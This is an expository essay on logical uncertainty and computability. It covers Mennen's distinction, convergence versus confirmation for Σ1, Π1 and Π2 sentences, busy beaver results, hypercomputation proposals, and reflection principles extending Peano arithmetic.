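A known calculation would settle questions about a particular digit of π, the outcome of a chess position or the primality of a number. Current definitions of logical uncertainty also include questions that no known calculation would settle, but they differ on which ones.

Logical uncertainty, as defined on LessWrong, is uncertainty about the implications of one's beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues quote a similar description from the researcher Paul Christiano, that a realistic agent is unsure of "the logically necessary consequences of its beliefs". By this definition, someone whose beliefs about numbers amount to the axioms of PA can be logically uncertain about whether PA implies the twin prime conjecture. But if the conjecture is independent of PA, someone who knew every implication of the axioms could still doubt whether it is true, and that doubt would not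 be logical uncertainty.

LessWrong gives "uncertainty about computations" as another phrase for the same idea. The two descriptions agree about the tower of one hundred 3s but differ over programs that may run forever, because such a program may have no output to be uncertain about. If "this program never halts" counts as a fact about a computation, then uncertainty about Goldbach's conjecture is logical uncertainty whether or not PA implies an answer.

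MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, gives the computational idea a stricter form. MacFie's "deductive uncertainty" is uncertainty about whether a statement has a proof or a refutation, measured by the odds at which a person would bet. MacFie considers only decidable problems, meaning families of yes-or-no questions for which a single program always gives the right answer. A single question will not do, because the best estimate for it is simply the truth, and a program could have the truth built in. So MacFie judges a method of estimation by its average score over a whole family of questions, with a limit on computing time. (If only the worst case counted, the best policy would be to answer one half every time, unless the method could solve the problem exactly.)

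The proposal is restricted to decidable problems because its bets must be settled. Gödel remarked that we can already estimate the probability of some general claims about integers, such as the claim that for each n, at least one digit of π between the nth and the n²th place is not 0. He thought the probability of this claim tends to 1 as one verifies it for larger and larger n. George Boolos, commenting on this, wondered for which n the probability would pass 0.999. MacFie objects that the claim may have neither a proof nor a refutation, so a bet on it has no defined outcome. Since the claim is a Π1 sentence, a counterexample would settle the bet against it, but if the claim is true and unprovable, the bet is never settled.

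The widest definition of logical uncertainty covers every sentence in the language of ZFC. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the goal as a program that takes any number N and returns the probability that the Nth such sentence is true. Their proposed test is much narrower. The program must give the probability that a number written as two 3s with arrows between them begins with a 1. With one arrow, 3↑3 is 3 to the power 3, or 27. With two, 3↑↑3 is a tower of three 3s, or 7,625,597,484,987, and with three, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many 3s. Each further arrow repeats the previous operation in the same way.

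Probably no one will ever compute the first digit of 3↑↑↑3. But 3↑↑↑3 and the numbers formed by adding more arrows are all powers of 3, and the leading digits of the powers of 3 follow Benford's law, which gives the digit d a frequency of log₁₀(1 + 1/d). If these numbers show no further pattern that a quick computation could exploit, the reasonable probability that the first digit is 1 is log₁₀ 2, or about 30 percent. A program passes the test if its answers approach that probability as the number of arrows grows, under a time limit too short for computing the digits. ZFC proves or disproves every sentence in the test and in the general version that the paper then defines.

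The paper contrasts this with older work in which a program may revise its probabilities forever and only the limit counts. Such a program can easily converge to 1 for every provable sentence and 0 for every refutable one, so all the difficulty lies in the sentences that ZFC leaves open. The two problems are quite different but have the same name. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) again covers both kinds of sentence, with an algorithm that assigns probabilities both to the outputs of long computations and to the twin prime conjecture.

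### Mennen's distinction

Alex Mennen proposes calling our uncertainty about a question logical if we know a procedure that would settle it but lack the resources to carry it out, and mathematical if we know no such procedure. Mennen's examples of logical uncertainty are whether a given large number is a semiprime (a product of two primes, as 8,633 is) and what the first digit of Graham's number is. Mennen's examples of mathematical uncertainty are the Collatz and twin prime conjectures.

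Graham's number comes from a problem in combinatorics and can be defined using only the arrows. The first number in a list is 3↑↑↑↑3, and each later number is 3↑...↑3, where the number of arrows equals the previous number in the list. Graham's number is the sixty-fourth. Writing it out is physically impossible, but the definition is a finite recipe for multiplying 3s, so the calculation would end.

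A known procedure makes the uncertainty logical because we then know in advance that a proof or a refutation exists, and we are unsure only which. Suppose a theory proves that a certain program always halts, printing "yes" for semiprimes and "no" for all other numbers. For any particular number, the theory can verify the program's run, as PA can for the tower's first digit, and so prove or refute the claim that the number is a semiprime. We have no such assurance for the twin prime conjecture, and Mennen holds that our uncertainty there is about "what is true, not about what can be proved".

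Mennen then argues that coherent probabilities fail for the first kind and are at least possible for the second. A complete extension of PA is a consistent theory that contains PA and, for every sentence of arithmetic, either the sentence or its negation. Garrabrant and colleagues note that coherent assignments correspond to probability distributions over complete extensions, where the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the extensions that contain it. Every extension contains all of PA's theorems, and PA disproves "8,633 is prime", so that sentence must have probability 0. If a sentence S is independent of PA, some extensions contain S and others contain its negation, and we can divide the weight between them 70 to 30 or in any other proportion. Mennen suggests using ordinary probability theory to reason about the distribution over complete theories that we would approach as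 time goes to infinity.

The division between the two halves of this argument does not exactly match Mennen's distinction. Whether coherence leaves room for doubt about a sentence depends on whether the sentence really is independent, while Mennen's classification depends on what procedures we know. For example, the four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough for any map in which neighbouring regions must differ. Before it was proved in 1976, nobody had a procedure that was certain to settle it, so the uncertainty was mathematical. But a coherent distribution over the complete extensions of any theory that proves it would already have given it probability 1.

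Mennen raises a different kind of caveat, about evidence. Ordinary probability theory handles some evidence about mathematics well, such as the result of a physical experiment or the hunch of an expert whose reasoning we cannot inspect, but it does not handle evidence from checking examples. By the usual rule for updating, the probability of S after learning E is P(S and E) divided by P(E). If E is "every even number from 4 to a billion is the sum of two primes", then E is a true bounded sentence and already has probability 1, so learning E leaves the probability of S unchanged.

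Mathematicians do treat such checks as evidence, sometimes with good reason. MacFie cites results showing that, for the four-colour theorem and some other claims, if there were any counterexamples, almost every sufficiently large instance would be one. Successfully four-colouring one large, randomly chosen map would therefore have been strong evidence for the theorem. But a coherent reasoner could not have used this evidence, because it would already have been certain that four colours were enough for that map. So Mennen concludes that we can reason about mathematical uncertainty with ordinary probability theory, but that it does not follow that we should.

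Mennen later added, in an exchange with commenters, that beliefs about whether a conjecture is true may not need to be probabilities, since nobody can settle a bet on the conjecture without a procedure for checking it. MacFie leaves such sentences out for a similar reason.

### The edge case

Σ1 sentences, and with them their Π1 negations, fit neither of Mennen's categories comfortably. His treatment of them runs as follows.

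1. Given that PA is Σ1-sound, a Σ1 sentence is true exactly when PA proves it.
2. Uncertainty about its truth is therefore also uncertainty about whether a proof exists, which is a reason to call it logical.
3. A false Σ1 sentence may have no refutation, so a search through all proofs may go on forever without an answer.
4. Anyone who tries to assign probabilities to Σ1 sentences in general therefore meets difficulties similar to those with arithmetical sentences of any kind.
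5. Mennen also doubts that uncertainty of this sort has any practical use, because nothing in the physical world appears to perform hypercomputation, that is, to compute what no Turing machine can.
6. He therefore reserves "logical uncertainty" for sentences known to be resolvable and leaves out those that are only resolvable if true, while granting that one could argue for including them.

Goldbach's conjecture raises this classification problem, but the Collatz and twin prime conjectures do not, because they are Π2 and the first step does not apply to them. MacFie cites a prediction by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger that a paper from around 2100 might announce that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999. Under Mennen's rule, that probability would not measure logical uncertainty, even though the conjecture is false exactly when PA refutes it.

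The rule also excludes "PA proves the twin prime conjecture". This sentence is only about what PA's axioms imply, so uncertainty about it is logical uncertainty by LessWrong's definition. But it is a Σ1 sentence, and nobody has shown that a search for its proof or refutation must end.

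## What an agent without hypercomputation can settle

Mennen leaves Σ1 sentences out of logical uncertainty partly because nothing in the physical world appears to perform hypercomputation. Yet an agent limited to ordinary computation can confirm a true Σ1 sentence. It can also arrange to end up with the right opinion about a false one, though it may never find out that its opinion is right.

### Deciding, confirming and converging

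A single program could settle the truth of sentences of a given kind in three senses. It decides them if it always stops with the right answer. It confirms them if it stops with the answer "true" for every true sentence and for no false one, though it may run forever on the false ones. It converges on them if it keeps outputting guesses and, for each sentence, all its guesses are right from some stage on, even if nothing indicates when it has reached that stage.

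A search for a witness confirms any true Σ1 sentence, and a search for a counterexample refutes any false Π1 sentence. No program confirms every true Π1 sentence, because such a program would let us solve the halting problem.

Π2 sentences are harder still. Adding an unused "there is a number" to a Π1 sentence, or an unused "for every number" to a Σ1 sentence, turns it into a Π2 sentence. No program can confirm every true Π2 sentence, because such a program would also confirm every true Π1 sentence, and no program can refute every false Π2 sentence, because such a program would also refute every false Σ1 sentence.

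| Can one program handle every sentence of this kind? | Decide | Confirm the true ones | Refute the false ones | Converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Σ1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Π1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Π2 | no | no | no | no |

A simple rule converges to the right answer for every Σ1 and Π1 sentence. At stage t, we run the corresponding program for t steps and guess "it halts" if it has halted by then, and "it never halts" otherwise. For the program that halves 8 until it reaches 1, the guess starts out wrong, changes after a few steps, and is right from then on. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the guess about the Goldbach program is right from the start. The rule changes its guess at most once for any program.

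But the rule never confirms the guess "it never halts". After a trillion steps without a halt, the program might run forever or might halt at the next step. A better rule could not remove this difficulty for every program. If an algorithm could compute, for any program, a stage after which the guess would not change, we could decide whether the program halts by running it to that stage and reading off the guess. No algorithm can decide this for every program.

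Hilary Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what happens to the idea of a decision procedure if the procedure may revise its answer any finite number of times. E. Mark Gold studied the same idea in the same volume of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Questions that such a procedure can answer are called limit-computable. Some need more than one revision. For example, to guess whether exactly one of two programs halts, we start with "no", switch to "yes" if one halts, and switch back to "no" if the other halts too.

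Godziszewski, in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, proposes that what mathematicians can know is exactly what they can converge on. Mathematicians already accept a method whose answer changes at most once, from "no" to "yes", since a search for a proof works that way. Godziszewski argues that they should then also accept a method whose answer changes once from "yes" to "no", and by extension any method whose answers eventually settle. The step from the first method to the others is doubtful. When a search finds a proof, the mathematician has the proof and can stop looking. Someone whose guess about Goldbach's conjecture has settled on the truth has nothing comparable to show that the guess won't change.

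### Why no guessing rule works for every Π2 sentence

For twin primes, we could guess "infinitely many" whenever we find a new pair and "finitely many" after a long gap. If there are infinitely many pairs and the long gaps keep coming, our guess will switch forever. We could instead always guess "infinitely many", but we would stay wrong forever if there were a last pair.

A version of Turing's argument shows that no computable rule converges on the truth about every Π2 sentence. Consider programs that run forever and sometimes print a star. "This program prints infinitely many stars" is a Π2 sentence, because it means that for every step there is a later step at which the program prints a star. Suppose some computable rule converged on the truth about every such program. We could then write a program D that applies the rule to D's own text, stage by stage. (A program can contain a description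 of itself, by the technique Gödel used to construct his sentence.) D prints a star only at stages where the rule's guess is "finitely many", and it prints one at every such stage.

If the guesses settle on "finitely many", D prints a star at every stage from then on, so it prints infinitely many. If they settle on "infinitely many", D prints no more stars. The guesses therefore either settle on the wrong answer or never settle, so no such rule exists.

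For the twin prime conjecture, two limits, one inside the other, are enough. Let the guess for s and t be "yes" if every number up to s has a twin pair above it that lies below t, and "no" otherwise. If we hold s fixed and increase t, the guess eventually stops changing. As s increases, these final guesses also stop changing, and the answer they reach is correct. *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy* (Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur, 1975) proved that repeating Gold's limit operation finitely many times yields every function definable in the language of arithmetic. But an agent that guesses one step at a time has only one limit available.

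The failure for Π2 sentences also affects an agent that cares only about Π1 sentences but wants to draw all their consequences. The theory whose axioms are those of PA together with every true Π1 sentence refutes every false Π2 sentence. If the twin prime conjecture is false, for example, then for some number n, "no twin pair lies above n" is a true Π1 sentence and therefore an axiom. The theory is also sound, so it refutes no true Π2 sentence. A rule that converged on what the theory proves would thus converge on the truth of Π2 sentences, which is impossible.

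Godziszewski credits the general theorem to the logician Robert Jeroslow. It covers theories in which theorems can be withdrawn but the verdict on each sentence eventually stops changing. If such a theory is consistent, contains PA and is closed under logical consequence, it omits some true Π1 sentence. Godziszewski adds that we get the same unlearnable theory if we add to PA only the Π1 sentences that are independent of it, and concludes that undecidable sentences cannot be learned. That wording is too strong, because we can converge on which Π1 sentences are independent of PA by guessing "independent" until a proof or a refutation turns up, and all the independent ones are true. We cannot converge on the full set of their consequences.

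### The busy beaver numbers

To say that an ordinary agent "cannot resolve" Π1 sentences should mean only that no single program decides all of them, which follows from Turing's theorem. For any finite list of these sentences, some program answers correctly because it stores the right answers. The difficulty is knowing which stored answers are right, and a proof can establish that for one sentence at a time.

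A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that moves along an endless tape of cells, reading and writing symbols. A finite table gives its next action for each combination of symbol and internal state. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine with n states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts. Anyone who knew S(n) could settle whether any such n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never stop. So no program can compute S(n) for every n.

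People have nevertheless found the first five values: 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. Tibor Radó, who introduced the numbers in 1962, called the four-state case "entirely hopeless" a year later, but Allen Brady proved its value in 1983. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. An online collaboration proved it in 2024, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how.

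The proof establishes whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. The machines that halt can be settled by running them, since none runs for more than about 47 million steps. For most of the others, the collaborators wrote programs that look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, contains no halting one, and that the machine cannot leave by taking a step. This generalises the argument that a program which starts with 8 and keeps adding 2 will never reach an odd number. No such method works for every machine, so the collaborators used many methods and proved the last thirteen cases individually. One of the thirteen falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. The proof assistant Coq checked the whole argument. Contributors finished a second version in Lean on 25 July 2026, according to the July issue of *TMBR* (2026), BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research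 digest.

The six-state value is still unknown. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 608 unsettled machines as of 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines as one, down from 999 at the end of August. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress to AI solvers. One of the remaining machines, called Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, to get 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts if at any point it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about as they would in fair coin tosses, halting becomes less and less likely as the sequence goes on. The wiki's contributors call such machines "probviously" non-halting, but nobody has proved that Antihydra never halts.

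Larger machines can represent well-known conjectures. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 25-state machine that halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false. In September 2026 Joseph Shunia published a 120-state machine that halts exactly if the Riemann hypothesis is false. The proof of the hypothesis in November also established that Shunia's machine never halts. Running the machine could not have established this, however long it ran.

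There are also known machines that standard set theory, ZFC, cannot settle. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes a machine with 7,910 states that presumably runs forever, though ZFC cannot prove that it does if ZFC is consistent. Later machines search for a contradiction in set theory. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists one with 748 states from later in 2016 and one with 432 from August 2025. Between 11 and 21 October 2026 the record fell four times, from 432 to 215. The figures are for ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, but both theories can prove the same machines non-halting.

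If ZF is consistent, the 215-state machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove this. ZF therefore cannot prove the value of S(215). If it could, it could also prove that the machine is still running after that many steps, which would imply that the machine never halts and that ZF is consistent. PA is weaker than ZF, so it cannot prove the value either. Since the five-state proof uses nothing beyond ZF, the first busy beaver number that ZF cannot determine is between the sixth and the 215th. Scott Aaronson has conjectured that it is no later than the 20th for ZF and no later than the 10th for PA.

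As with the contradiction hunter for PA, anyone who is sure that ZF is consistent has no doubt about the 215-state machine.

### Oracles and their levels

In 1939 Turing described an otherwise ordinary machine that can, at any step, ask an "oracle" a question and use the answer. The oracle is a device that correctly answers questions of a certain kind by unspecified means. Hypercomputation would need an oracle whose answers no ordinary program can compute.

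A machine with a halting oracle can decide any Σ1 or Π1 sentence with one query. It can also determine whether PA or ZFC proves a given sentence. A commenter on *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* points out that such a machine would give us all of formalist mathematics, meaning everything that follows from recognisable axioms, but not all truths about the integers.

With a halting oracle, we can refute any false Π2 sentence but may be unable to confirm a true one. Take the twin prime conjecture. For each n, we can use the oracle to decide whether there is a pair of twin primes above n. If the conjecture is false, we will eventually reach an n with no pair above it. If it is true, we will find that there is a pair above every n we check, but we will never finish checking. We are in the same position with Π1 sentences when we have no oracle.

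No machine with a halting oracle can decide all Π2 sentences. Suppose one did. We could replace its oracle with the rule of guessing that a program never halts until we see it halt, and run the machine repeatedly, for longer each time, updating the guesses between runs. The original machine consults its oracle only finitely many times before it stops, so once our guesses for those questions are right and the run is long enough, our imitation gives the same answer. We would then have a rule that converges on every Π2 sentence, but we used the program D to show that no such rule exists.

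This argument shows that if a machine with a halting oracle can decide a question, an ordinary agent can converge on the answer. Conversely, if an ordinary agent can converge on the answer, a machine with a halting oracle can decide the question. After each of the agent's guesses, the machine uses the oracle to check whether a program that searches for a later change of guess would ever halt. If it wouldn't, the current guess is correct and the machine can stop. Without the oracle, the agent can't generally tell when its guess is final.

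Turing's halting theorem also applies to machines with a halting oracle, because a program that does the opposite of what a proposed halting decider predicts can use the oracle too. Deciding whether these machines halt requires a stronger oracle, which also decides every Π2 sentence. Machines with the stronger oracle have their own halting problem, and so on without end.

The Beeping Busy Beaver function belongs to the second level. Its machines beep whenever they are in a certain state, and the function gives the latest step at which any n-state machine that beeps only finitely often can beep. "This machine beeps infinitely often" is a Π2 sentence, and even a halting oracle is not enough to compute the function. Aaronson, in *Striking new Beeping Busy Beaver champion*, contrasts its "super-uncomputable growth" with ordinary uncomputable growth. Its value for four states is 32,779,478, while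 S(4) is 107. According to the August 2026 issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR*, a contributor known as carrino completed the proof of that value that month with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. So people can prove individual values even of a function that a halting oracle could not compute.

### Whether a physical device could do it

The simplest proposal is an accelerating machine, which would take one second for its first step, half a second for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in two seconds. It could run a program and turn on a lamp if the program halted. If the lamp were still dark after two seconds, we would know that the program never halts. Bertrand Russell said in 1936 that running through all the digits of π in this way is "medically impossible" rather than logically impossible.

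The lamp in this design changes at most once, so it has a natural final state. If we wanted to know whether a program prints infinitely many stars and had the lamp switch at every star, the description would not determine the lamp's final state. The physical objections are more serious, because the moving parts would have to exceed the speed of light or shrink without limit, and a long computation would need unlimited memory.

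General relativity suggests another design, in which the computer runs at normal speed but has infinite time. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, a computer can run forever, with its entire run in the past of some event that an observer reaches in finite time. The computer sends a signal if the program halts. If no signal has arrived by the time the observer reaches the event, the program never halts. The equations for an idealised rotating black hole describe a spacetime of this kind, and in 2002 Gábor Etesi and István Németi proposed a setup in which the observer falls into such a black hole while the computer orbits outside.

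John Earman and John Norton pointed out in 1993 that signals from the computer's endless future would reach the observer with their energy magnified without limit. Even faint background radiation would be magnified too, and many physicists expect this to destroy the region inside the black hole that the plan depends on. The computer would also have to survive forever and never run out of memory or fuel.

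In *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004), the logician Martin Davis objected to a different group of proposals. Hava Siegelmann had shown that certain neural networks can compute things that Turing machines cannot if their connection strengths are arbitrary real numbers with infinitely many digits. Davis replied that these networks produce uncomputable answers only because uncomputable numbers were put into them. The digits of a single connection strength can list the answers to every halting question, and the network only has to read them. Nobody knows how to set or measure a physical quantity to infinitely many digits.

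These objections do not prove that hypercomputation is physically impossible. But each proposal relies on unlimited speed, time, memory or precision, and nobody has shown how to supply it. Ordinary quantum computers cannot perform hypercomputation, since a Turing machine can simulate them, though slowly. Mennen's assumption about the physical world is therefore reasonable on present evidence.

### Testing an alleged oracle

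Suppose someone gives us a device that they claim is a halting oracle. If it answers "halts", we can run the program and, if the answer is right, eventually see it halt. If it answers "never halts", running the program can expose a mistake but can never show that the answer is right. A device that errs only about programs with enormous running times would pass every test we had time for. Any finite record of correct answers could also come from a stored list, so no such record would prove that the device does more than an ordinary computer.

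We could ask for a ZFC proof with each answer of "never halts". This would settle many cases, but infinitely many programs never halt and have no ZFC proof that they never halt.

We can at least reduce how much we have to take on trust. Suppose that, according to the device, 613 of a thousand programs halt. We run all thousand in parallel until 613 have halted. If the count is right, the other 387 never will, so a single ten-bit number replaces a thousand separate answers. We have confirmed that at least 613 halt, and we rely on the device only for the claim that no more do.

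Quantum information theory gives another way to check the answer "halts". In a non-local game, a verifier sends one question each to two provers and checks their answers against a rule. The provers have unlimited computing power but cannot communicate. They may share entangled particles, whose measurement results can be correlated in ways that no plan agreed in advance could reproduce. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) showed in *MIP\*=RE* how to convert any program into such a game. The provers can win with probability 1 if the program halts, but with probability at most 1/2 if it never halts.

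If the program never halts, the provers have less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning twenty games in a row, so twenty straight wins are strong evidence that it halts. The verifier's work depends on the length of the program's text, not on how long the program runs, so the game could establish that a program halts even if nobody could run it to the end. But the verifier has to be sure that the provers are not communicating. A loss does not show that the program never halts, because the provers may have played badly.

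There is now a counterpart for the answer "never halts". The games above use the standard model of entanglement, in which each prover measures a separate part of a shared system. In the more general commuting-operator model, both provers measure the same system, but the order of their measurements must make no difference. Lin (2025) proved in *MIPco = coRE* that under this model we can convert any program into a game that the provers can win with probability 1 (or as near to 1 as they like) if the program never halts, but only with a probability below one half if it halts.

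The two models give opposite results because we approach the best winning probability from opposite sides. A program can compute rising lower bounds under the standard model by trying more and more finite strategies, while a known algorithm computes falling upper bounds under the commuting-operator model. If the two models always agreed, we could compute both bounds until they were close enough to decide halting. No program can decide halting, so the models must disagree about some games. This disagreement settled Connes's embedding problem, a long-standing question about operator algebras, in the negative.

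In Lin's game, provers who win repeatedly give good evidence that the program never halts, whichever model describes the world, since the general model allows every strategy that the standard one does. But real provers might be unable to win. If provers limited to the standard model could win more than half the time for every program that never halts, we could find their strategies by an ordinary search and so decide halting, which no algorithm can do. For some programs that never halt, winning would therefore require entanglement that the standard model does not allow. Lin notes that a suitable game could in theory test whether such entanglement exists, but the known example has about 10²⁰ possible questions and answers, far too many for an experiment.

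## Stronger axioms, and whether every undecidable sentence has a truth value

Mathematicians know many truths that PA cannot prove, because they also accept stronger axioms. One example is Goodstein's theorem, for which Reuben Goodstein published a short proof in 1944.

It uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. For each number in a Goodstein sequence, we write the number in its current base and then put ω wherever the base appears. The sequence from 4 begins like this:

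| Base | Number | In that base | With ω for the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 3²·2 + 3·2 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 4²·2 + 4·2 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 5²·2 + 5·2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 6²·2 + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The numbers grow, but the ordinals fall at every step. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, since ω replaces the base whatever it is, but subtracting 1 lowers the ordinal. A falling sequence of ordinals always ends. From ω, for example, the next step down must land on a natural number, and however large that number is, only finitely many steps remain. So the ordinals reach 0, and so do the numbers.

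All these ordinals lie below ε₀ (epsilon zero), the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. PA can code them as numbers, and for each ordinal below ε₀ it proves that every descent from there ends. It cannot prove this for all of them at once. If it could, it would prove its own consistency, by an argument that Gerhard Gentzen found in 1936. Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in PA and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal, so a single such proof would start a descent that never ends. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, notes that almost everyone regards the other principles in Gentzen's proof as finitary, meaning that they do not rely on infinite collections.

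Set theory gives a quicker proof of PA's consistency. It can define truth for sentences of arithmetic, and it proves that PA's axioms are true and that the rules of logic lead only from truths to truths. Since 0 = 1 is false, PA does not prove it. This argument cannot be carried out in PA because, by a theorem of Alfred Tarski, no formula in the language of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth.

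### What could justify a further axiom

These proofs will not reassure someone who doubts PA, because each assumes something that PA does not prove. But most people do accept PA, and a further question is whether that gives them a reason to accept stronger axioms.

One natural addition is a reflection principle, the axiom that what PA proves is true. Local reflection is the collection of all sentences of the form "if PA proves S, then S". Taking S to be 0 = 1 gives PA's consistency. By Löb's theorem, PA proves such a sentence only when it proves S. Uniform reflection is stronger and consists of all sentences of the form "for every number n, if PA proves that n has P, then n has P".

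According to the implicit commitment thesis, anyone who accepts a theory is already committed to principles of this kind. One argument for the thesis starts from the fact that, for each number n, PA proves "if n codes a PA proof of S, then S". This is because PA proves S if n codes such a proof, and otherwise proves that n does not. But PA usually cannot prove the general statement that the conditional holds for every n, which is the reflection principle for S.

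*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) presents two principles that close this gap. The first, invariance, is that our commitments do not change when we axiomatise the same theory differently, provided that a very weak theory can verify the change. We may therefore add all the separate statements about n to PA's axioms. The second, also called reflection, is that if our axioms verifiably include "n has P" for each n, we are committed to "every number has P". Together they imply that anyone who accepts PA is committed to at least uniform reflection.

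The argument depends mainly on the second principle, which a critic can reject. PA together with "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory that proves each of the separate statements but contradicts the general one. It would be strange to accept PA and believe that theory, but it is harder to show that suspending judgement about the general statement is irrational.

Cheng (2026), in *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*, calls the commitment thesis contested and gives further reasons for preferring "PA is consistent" to its denial. PA plus the denial proves its own inconsistency. The denial also adds no strength, since some translation turns every theorem of PA plus the denial into a theorem of PA. No such translation exists for PA plus "PA is consistent". Cheng adds that calling the denial false presupposes the standard interpretation of arithmetic, so that objection will not persuade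 someone who doubts that there is one.

### Turing's and Feferman's sequences

If we add "PA is consistent" to PA, the new theory cannot prove its own consistency, so we can add that too. Stage 0 is PA, and each later finite stage adds the statement that the previous stage is consistent. Stage ω combines all the finite stages, stage ω + 1 adds the statement that stage ω is consistent, and so on. In 1939 Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence, some sequence of this kind proves it by stage ω + 1.

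The proof of that result relies on a trick, so it doesn't give a real way around incompleteness. To state that a theory is consistent, we need a program that lists its axioms, and different programs can list the same axioms. Suppose a program lists the axioms of PA while checking whether each even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes, and adds 0 = 1 to the list if it finds one that isn't. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program lists only PA's axioms. PA proves that if the listed theory is consistent, then Goldbach's conjecture is true, because a counterexample would put 0 = 1 on the list. So if we add to PA the statement that the theory listed by this program is consistent, we can prove the conjecture immediately.

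Turing's rules fix the descriptions of PA and of the finite stages, so the trick can't be used before stage ω, where we must choose a program to list the stages being combined. We choose one that also searches for a counterexample and, if it finds one, adds a later stage to the list instead of 0 = 1. Stage ω would then prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent.

To know that the added axiom is true, we would have to know that the program never finds a counterexample, which is what we wanted to prove. Turing recognised this, and Walsh quotes his remark that the theorem "as usual is of no value", since such a proof would assume its conclusion.

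Turing also conjectured that sequences built from local reflection would prove every true sentence of arithmetic. Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962 but showed that sequences built from uniform reflection do prove every true sentence. In *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024), Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger give a simpler proof. For any sentence S, they construct a program that arranges numbers in an order that has no infinite descending sequence if and only if S is true. Repeating uniform reflection along that order yields a theory that proves induction along the order, and therefore S.

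This recipe works for false sentences too. If S is false, the order has an endless descent, and the resulting theory proves S because it is unsound. The proof therefore gives us no more reason to believe S than we have to believe that the order has no endless descent.

Pakhomov and colleagues show that a sequence of order type ω + 1, an endless run followed by one more item, is enough to prove any true Π2 sentence. The twin prime conjecture is a Π2 sentence, so if it is true, some program for such an order leads to a proof of it. But no computation can pick out the right programs in general. Suppose a program listed only trustworthy descriptions and included enough of them to prove every true Π1 sentence. Combining the resulting theories would give a single theory that proves all those sentences, and no such theory exists.

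We might use only natural descriptions, the kind a mathematician would write down without S in mind. Walsh explains that nobody has a precise definition of "natural" here, so we can't yet say how much such sequences would prove.

### Larger infinities and absolute undecidability

Mathematicians can also judge a new axiom by its consequences. Large cardinal axioms assert that there are infinite sets far bigger than any that ZFC provides. Harvey Friedman has found sentences about finite combinatorial objects that ZFC cannot prove but that follow from these axioms, and in 2025 he announced one that is explicitly Π1. Cheng concludes that our reasons for accepting an independent sentence are decisive if ZFC proves it, good if proving it requires the smaller large cardinals, and unsettled if proving it requires the very large ones. Feferman and others have questioned whether Friedman's examples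 are natural mathematics or were made for logicians.

We can accept a Π1 sentence proved from large cardinal axioms without believing that the cardinals exist. We only need to believe that the theory used in the proof is consistent, because a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic proves no false Π1 sentence. Someone who thinks that huge infinite sets are a fiction can therefore still accept Friedman's Π1 sentence if they think the theory is consistent. For a Π2 sentence, they would need to think that the theory is Σ1-sound.

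John Steel has described a pattern that also reassures set theorists. The natural strong theories that people have studied disagree about infinite sets, but given any two of them, one proves every arithmetical sentence that the other proves. This counts in favour of those sentences, although it again depends on the undefined word "natural".

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel argued that either the human mind can prove more about numbers than any machine can, or there are absolutely undecidable problems, or both. An absolutely undecidable problem is one that no proof available to the human mind will ever settle, whatever axioms people come to accept. If a program could list everything that people can prove, and all of it is true, then by the incompleteness theorem the list omits a true Π1 sentence. If no program could, the mind is not a machine in this respect. The argument does not show which of these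 holds. Gödel hoped that there were no absolutely undecidable problems. Alvir, in Wolchover's survey, says that Gödel often discussed an endless sequence of ever stronger systems in which every well-posed question might be answered, and that the mathematical results alone cannot settle whether it would be.

### Isaacson's thesis

In 1987 the philosopher Daniel Isaacson proposed that PA proves exactly the properly arithmetical truths, meaning those we can perceive directly from our grasp of the natural numbers or directly from other such truths. Goodstein's theorem and the consistency of PA are true, but on his view we recognise their truth only through "hidden higher-order concepts", such as infinite ordinals or the notion of a formal proof. Isaacson sees no gap in PA's account of arithmetic, because the truths PA cannot prove use the language of arithmetic to encode such concepts.

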